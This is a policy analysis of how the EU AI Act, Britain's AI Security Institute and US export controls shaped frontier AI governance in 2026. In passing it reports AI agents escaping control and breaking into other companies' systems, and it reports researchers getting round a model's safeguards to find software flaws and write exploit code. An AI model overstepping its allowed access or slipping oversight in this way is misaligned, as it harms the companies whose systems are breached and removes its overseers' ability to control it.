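Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the Code. All the leading American developers except Meta and xAI therefore accepted the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it was apparently more worried about copyright and transparency than about the safety duties that opponents of frontier rules usually attack. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

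Signatures on the Code are weak evidence of European power, because most of these companies had already accepted voluntary safety principles in Seoul. The Code also has less legal weight than its detail suggests. Signatories can use it to show that they comply, but Schwab and colleagues explain that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so the most detailed safety rules bind only the companies that chose them.

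### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and a regulation on how to use them took effect on 10 August. The regulation covers the technical means of access to models, the choice of independent experts, and the procedure for fines (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The Commission started with the mildest of these powers, the request for information. By 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad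 sztuczną inteligencją*. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law, but it can lead to a formal investigation.

The safety questions asked how companies secure their models, whether outside experts test them, and how the companies monitor them after release. Virkkunen has called testing by outside experts an obligation under the Act. Schwab and colleagues, however, find that even the EU does not require third-party testing. If they are right, the Commission will find it harder to insist on outside testing with Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, than with OpenAI.

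OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention. Euronews reported that both voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's break-ins and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it. On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said the Office had received their incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

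This weakens any system that relies on developers to report. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however large the fine.

### The exemption for testing

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. This may be why the November questions asked where in the EU the incidents had effects.

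Because the EU regulates foreign developers through conditions on sales, its power over a model that exists only inside an American laboratory is much less certain than its power over one that Europeans can buy. If courts accept the lawyers' reading, the EU could still ask how a developer tests the models it already sells. But it would have little power over an accident with an unreleased model, which may be the developer's most capable.

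### The AI Office's capacity

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that the office's safety unit has about 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. That is about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions. Four people can read a company's documents and ask good questions about them, but they can't thoroughly test every model the company releases.

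A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio and Anderljung, can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until the environments are ready, the Office will probably depend on developers for much of its evidence.

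### Whether developers have changed their models or tests

The best examples of European law changing how American technology companies behave come from laws other than frontier AI rules. X's limits on training Grok with Europeans' posts slightly altered a model that people also use outside Europe. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google stopped favouring its other services in search results, according to etailment. The Google case shows that EU enforcement can change a large American company's behaviour, but a company can vary a search page by country far more easily than it can vary a trained model.

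The evidence on transparency under the AI Act is discouraging. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions of their training data, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates. The Commission could not yet impose fines at that time, so developers may have disclosed more since.

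The Code commits its signatories to human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. Schwab and colleagues found these tests in only two of the 101 documents they studied: the Code and AISI's 2024 description of its own methods. If developers run such tests, the Code may not be the only reason, since they could have adopted them from AISI.

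The August requests may have had a more direct influence, because the Commission sent guidance with them on how outside evaluation should work. OpenAI and Anthropic may also report changes when they answer the November questions, but the Act may not be the reason for those changes, since the break-ins were embarrassing and several American states are also investigating. It would be more convincing evidence if a developer added a test after the AI Office objected, or postponed a release to finish such a test.

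### What twenty jurisdictions require

The EU's influence would also grow if other governments copied its rules. Schwab and colleagues compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, France and Germany, to find out what governments outside the United States and China have adopted.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed official texts, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They included texts that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or that dealt with risks specific to such AI. They recorded every provision in their four areas, along with the party it addressed and its legal force. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

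Of the 382 provisions identified, 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU accounted for 26 of these and Brazil for 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. The percentage gives every provision the same weight, whether the duty is important or trivial.

The EU is almost alone in requiring developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues also conclude that no other jurisdiction places a binding duty on developers to do this, but their detailed findings include an exception. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law on AI. South Korea's class of most powerful models starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and a model must meet two further conditions to belong to it.

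Governments have shown little interest in copying the AI Act's rules for models. Several have adopted its concept of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chile's bill follows the Act closely, but two local experts did not expect it to advance in its present form. Switzerland has no comparable law, which one expert attributed to the Act's reach beyond the EU. If other countries also rely on that reach, they have less reason to write their own rules.

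The study acknowledges that the EU was likely to score well because some of its categories come from the AI Act. It also records what texts require rather than what companies do. One expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the study lists no binding law for Japan.

### Leicht's criticism

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that using domestic law to influence American developers never worked very well and has become harmful. He wrote this in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the model rules and the summer's incidents occurred.

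He accepts that developers would struggle to maintain a separate product for Europe, and thinks this makes conditions for selling there a form of control over development. He also considers the Code's safety chapter a "very effective implementation tool". But he argues that a developer would ask the American government to intervene as soon as a rule became burdensome. He is also unsure that the Code's transparency rules add enough to California's law to justify the effort. And he thinks this kind of influence weakens over time, because it works best when officials negotiate the rules quietly, and AI now attracts too much attention for that.

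Leicht sees several kinds of harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. Open talk of constraining the United States makes treaties harder to get, even those that would have constrained it only incidentally. Countries also use up bargaining power that they need for their own interests to secure benefits for the whole world. Finally, safety advocates lose credibility on work he would rather they did, such as helping to defend a country against the misuse of AI.

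Events since January count somewhat against Leicht's pessimism about enforcement. The Commission received its powers on time, questioned more than 30 companies and got answers from those it asked about safety. But answering questions requires little of companies, and Leicht's prediction concerns burdensome demands, such as an order to withdraw a popular model. The Commission hasn't yet made any demands of that kind.

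His claim about harm, which rests on his reading of American politics, is plausible. It is a better argument against new European rules than against enforcing existing ones, because the EU has already borne most of the political consequences of adopting those. Abandoning them now might also lead developers to expect that they can wait out the next law. Public attention may in some cases have the opposite effect from the one he describes. After an AI agent has broken into other companies' systems, a government may find it harder to justify defending a developer against safety questions than asking them.

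Schwab and colleagues address Leicht's case directly and say that nobody could yet settle it from the published record. Their results partly support him, because governments outside the EU that deal with models at all mostly build the capacity to observe them and impose no duties on developers. But Schwab and colleagues disagree that work on deployment is enough, because duties on users can't easily replace duties on developers. They accept that no single country of this kind can write a treaty that binds the leading laboratories, but they think such countries can still build the machinery a treaty would need and close gaps in their own law before anyone agrees on what to ban.

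This rebuts the claim that such countries can do nothing useful about frontier development, but it doesn't show that an American developer would change its behaviour, which Leicht doubts most.

### Britain's different sources of power

Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a developer would lose much less by delaying a release there. Developers would have the most reason to delay if a British rule required different precautions from the EU's. A rule that accepted the same tests as the EU would add little to their costs, and would let Britain benefit from the EU's larger market without being a member. Ministers who want to show that Britain has left EU law behind may not like this option.

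AISI would give Britain an advantage in designing and checking the tests. But Schwab and colleagues point out that it has no statutory mandate and can't compel a developer to change a model. Of the evaluation bodies they found in eleven jurisdictions, only the EU's AI Office could act on its results. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in two laws on online safety and crime, but none places a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

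Britain could also put pressure on foreign developers through the British companies that buy their models. Banks tend to follow their regulator's guidance even when it isn't law, because the regulator supervises them continually. If British regulators told banks to prefer models that AISI had tested, a developer that refused testing could lose valuable business without Parliament passing a law. Small companies would gain little directly, although they would often be buying the same models.

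Google DeepMind's presence in London gives Britain power over the company that doesn't depend on sales. Parliament could require it to contain its tests and report accidents while a model is still in development, when the AI Act's reach is in dispute. Such a law is needed, since Virkkunen named Google DeepMind among the developers whose agents had escaped control, according to Punto Informatico. The law would cover only one frontier developer, and Google might respond by moving the riskiest work abroad. But moving a research team is slower and more expensive than delaying a product, so such narrow duties probably wouldn't make Google leave.

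## How American policy limits European and British choices

Britain and the EU both have to consider how the American government would react to a frontier law. Opponents of such laws warn that Washington will retaliate against countries that regulate American developers, and that investment will move to the United States, where developers face no similar rules. American leaders have made many threats over European technology law. But when Europeans lost access to American models in June 2026, and British testers lost some of their access in September, Washington cited national security, not European regulation.

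### Threats and measures

Vance said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on its technology companies. He did not name a penalty, but that August Trump threatened to restrict exports of protected American technology and chips, as Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* recalls. In December the US Trade Representative's office listed Mistral among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course. Retaliation could therefore hurt a company that many opponents of frontier rules want to protect.

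Trump made another threat in July 2026, after the Commission announced its €890 million fine against Google. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission took up its powers over model providers a few days later anyway.

Washington has acted on some of its complaints. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the AI Act, and four campaigners from entering the United States. The department objected to the EU's rules for online platforms, which it considered censorship, not to AI safety rules.

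In December 2025 the United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It reportedly did so out of frustration with wider trade talks, which included disputes over Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain had no frontier AI law, but that did not protect the agreement.

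The threat of American retaliation is real, but the known cases concern competition, online speech, tax and trade. Safety testing costs American companies much less than a large fine or a tax on their revenue, so the US government may have less reason to oppose it. However, Leicht expects developers to seek the government's help against more burdensome demands.

### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

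Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

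The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including its low-cost Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

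Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't fully check either side's account. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter was not public and cited a single-source report that officials were worried about a Chinese-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Politics may also have played a part, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a "bitter four-month standoff" between Anthropic and the administration.

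The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

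The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let selected organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again, and it exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the controls. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence.

As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter and promised American officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter ending the controls that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. After the legal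 requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could use Mythos, so an informal approval process had partly replaced the licence.

### British testers lose access and regain it

AISI then found that it too depended on Washington. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI was, however, able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

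Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

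Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, but the other reports describe a request to two companies about one British institute. The narrower version is better supported. It is also unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, which came several weeks before the request was reported.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change, while Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The only model he named was Google's, although the White House request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's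 *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about future testing but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

A British testing law might have helped by requiring OpenAI to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not have made the American government allow the submission. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably have delayed the British release.

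### Why both sides cite these events

French politicians from left to right drew the same lesson from the June directive. Gabriel Attal, who leads Macron's party, called Anthropic the Americans' "Strait of Hormuz", after the sea passage that carries much of the world's oil. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, wanted faster support for Mistral. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. France's advisory council on AI warned that giving up frontier research would leave Europe defenceless, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*.

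Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains why Europe wants independence, but it is weaker evidence that Europe can achieve it, because a frontier model goes out of date much sooner than a satellite.

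The same events can support the case for staying close to Washington. Five days after the directive, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies access to the blocked models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Britain's testers regained access within weeks of the reported request, apparently through persuasion, whereas building a European laboratory would have taken years. Narayan lobbied Washington but also argued that Britain should develop more technology of its own, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

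Good relations can shorten a cut-off, but they did not prevent one. Access that depends on a minister's lobbying is also unreliable for a hospital or bank that needs a model every day. Proposals for sovereign capability address the longer term but would offer little help in the next few years.

Neither lesson is an argument against safety rules. The June directive treated France, which is subject to the AI Act, exactly like Britain, which has no such law. In September, Washington singled out Britain's testers. Holding back on regulation may still please American officials, but in 2026 it did not secure reliable access.

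American companies may also lose customers because of these interruptions. CEPA, an American think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese models. Neither gives sales figures. If they are right, the United States has its own reason to offer allies firmer guarantees, and Europeans could ask for those guarantees without giving up their rules.

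### Whether the United States is unregulated

The argument about investment assumes that developers in America are free of government interference. This was more or less true in 2023, but by December 2026 they were subject to state laws, federal pressure and their own voluntary commitments.

| Measure | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state | Law, in force |
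| New York's RAISE Act | Safety and reporting duties for frontier developers | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Export controls on models | The Commerce Department required licences for two Anthropic models | Applied and withdrawn in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other partners | Order in force, but voluntary for developers |
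| Requests to limit or delay access | Applied to GPT-5.6 and reportedly to AISI's testing | Practice, without a published rule |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory audits, incident reports and emergency orders to stop a model | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Bill |

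Federal policy is hard to describe because practice has differed from the official text. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly did not authorise compulsory licences or approval for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses the processes it creates, including secret National Security Agency tests of models' cyber abilities.

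Under the voluntary American system, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed, but said that this should not become the normal procedure. Most models reach the public without such intervention, so Tech Policy Press may overstate the case when it calls the American practice a "de-facto licensing regime". But the Council on Foreign Relations is right that the government, not the companies, now makes the final decision on which models are too dangerous.

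American policy can be worse for a developer than the AI Act, which requires no approval before release. The American government took Anthropic's best products off the market for 19 days without published criteria. Giving officials the full 30 days of early access could by itself take as long as the one-month delay that opponents of European rules fear. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, because it wanted to know in advance what the government could demand.

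These controls are still a poor substitute for safety law. They focus on cyberattacks and national security, officials can apply them to one company and spare another, and they give the public little information. They also protect Americans first, and a federal tester who finds a dangerous ability in a model has no duty to tell the French or British government.

### What Congress may do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained full control of six more states, which may legislate faster than Congress.

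The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act does not clearly cover internal use. In November, the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

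None of this is certain to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", although he has been willing to restrict individual models. A European government that waits for a federal law could be waiting until after the 2028 presidential election.

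The EU is pursuing negotiations without waiting for Congress. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported in November that the Commission was renewing its push for a global agreement, hoping the election had weakened Trump. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity in working with Congress but expected it to take time.

### What depends on American inaction

Of the competitiveness arguments, the one about investment depends most on American policy. If California requires developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and perhaps submit to audits, a company avoids few obligations by moving researchers there from London. Sunak's successors can no longer say, as they once could, that Britain would be acting almost alone if it required reporting. They can still say so about compulsory testing, because no American law yet requires developers to submit their models to a government tester.

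The race argument would also be much weaker if the United States regulated AI, because it assumes that rivals' governments will leave their own developers alone. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States could regulate AI at home, as China and European states do, without stifling competition. China would remain a rival whatever law the United States passed, but European and British ministers have mostly worried about losing companies and investment to the United States.

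Other competitiveness arguments would still apply if the United States regulated frontier AI. Compliance would still burden Mistral more than Google. European manufacturers would still fall behind foreign competitors if a European rule delayed a new model, unless the American rule had already delayed it everywhere.

Dependence on American models could become a bigger problem. A US federal law that let officials block dangerous models might also let them decide which foreigners could use the approved ones. Europeans would then have safer suppliers but no stronger right to use their models.

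A duty to test models in American law would not remove the risk of retaliation, because Washington might still object when a European regulator enforced a similar duty against an American company. The United States has its own competition laws, and its Justice Department had already won a case against Google over its search monopoly when Trump attacked the EU for fining the company.
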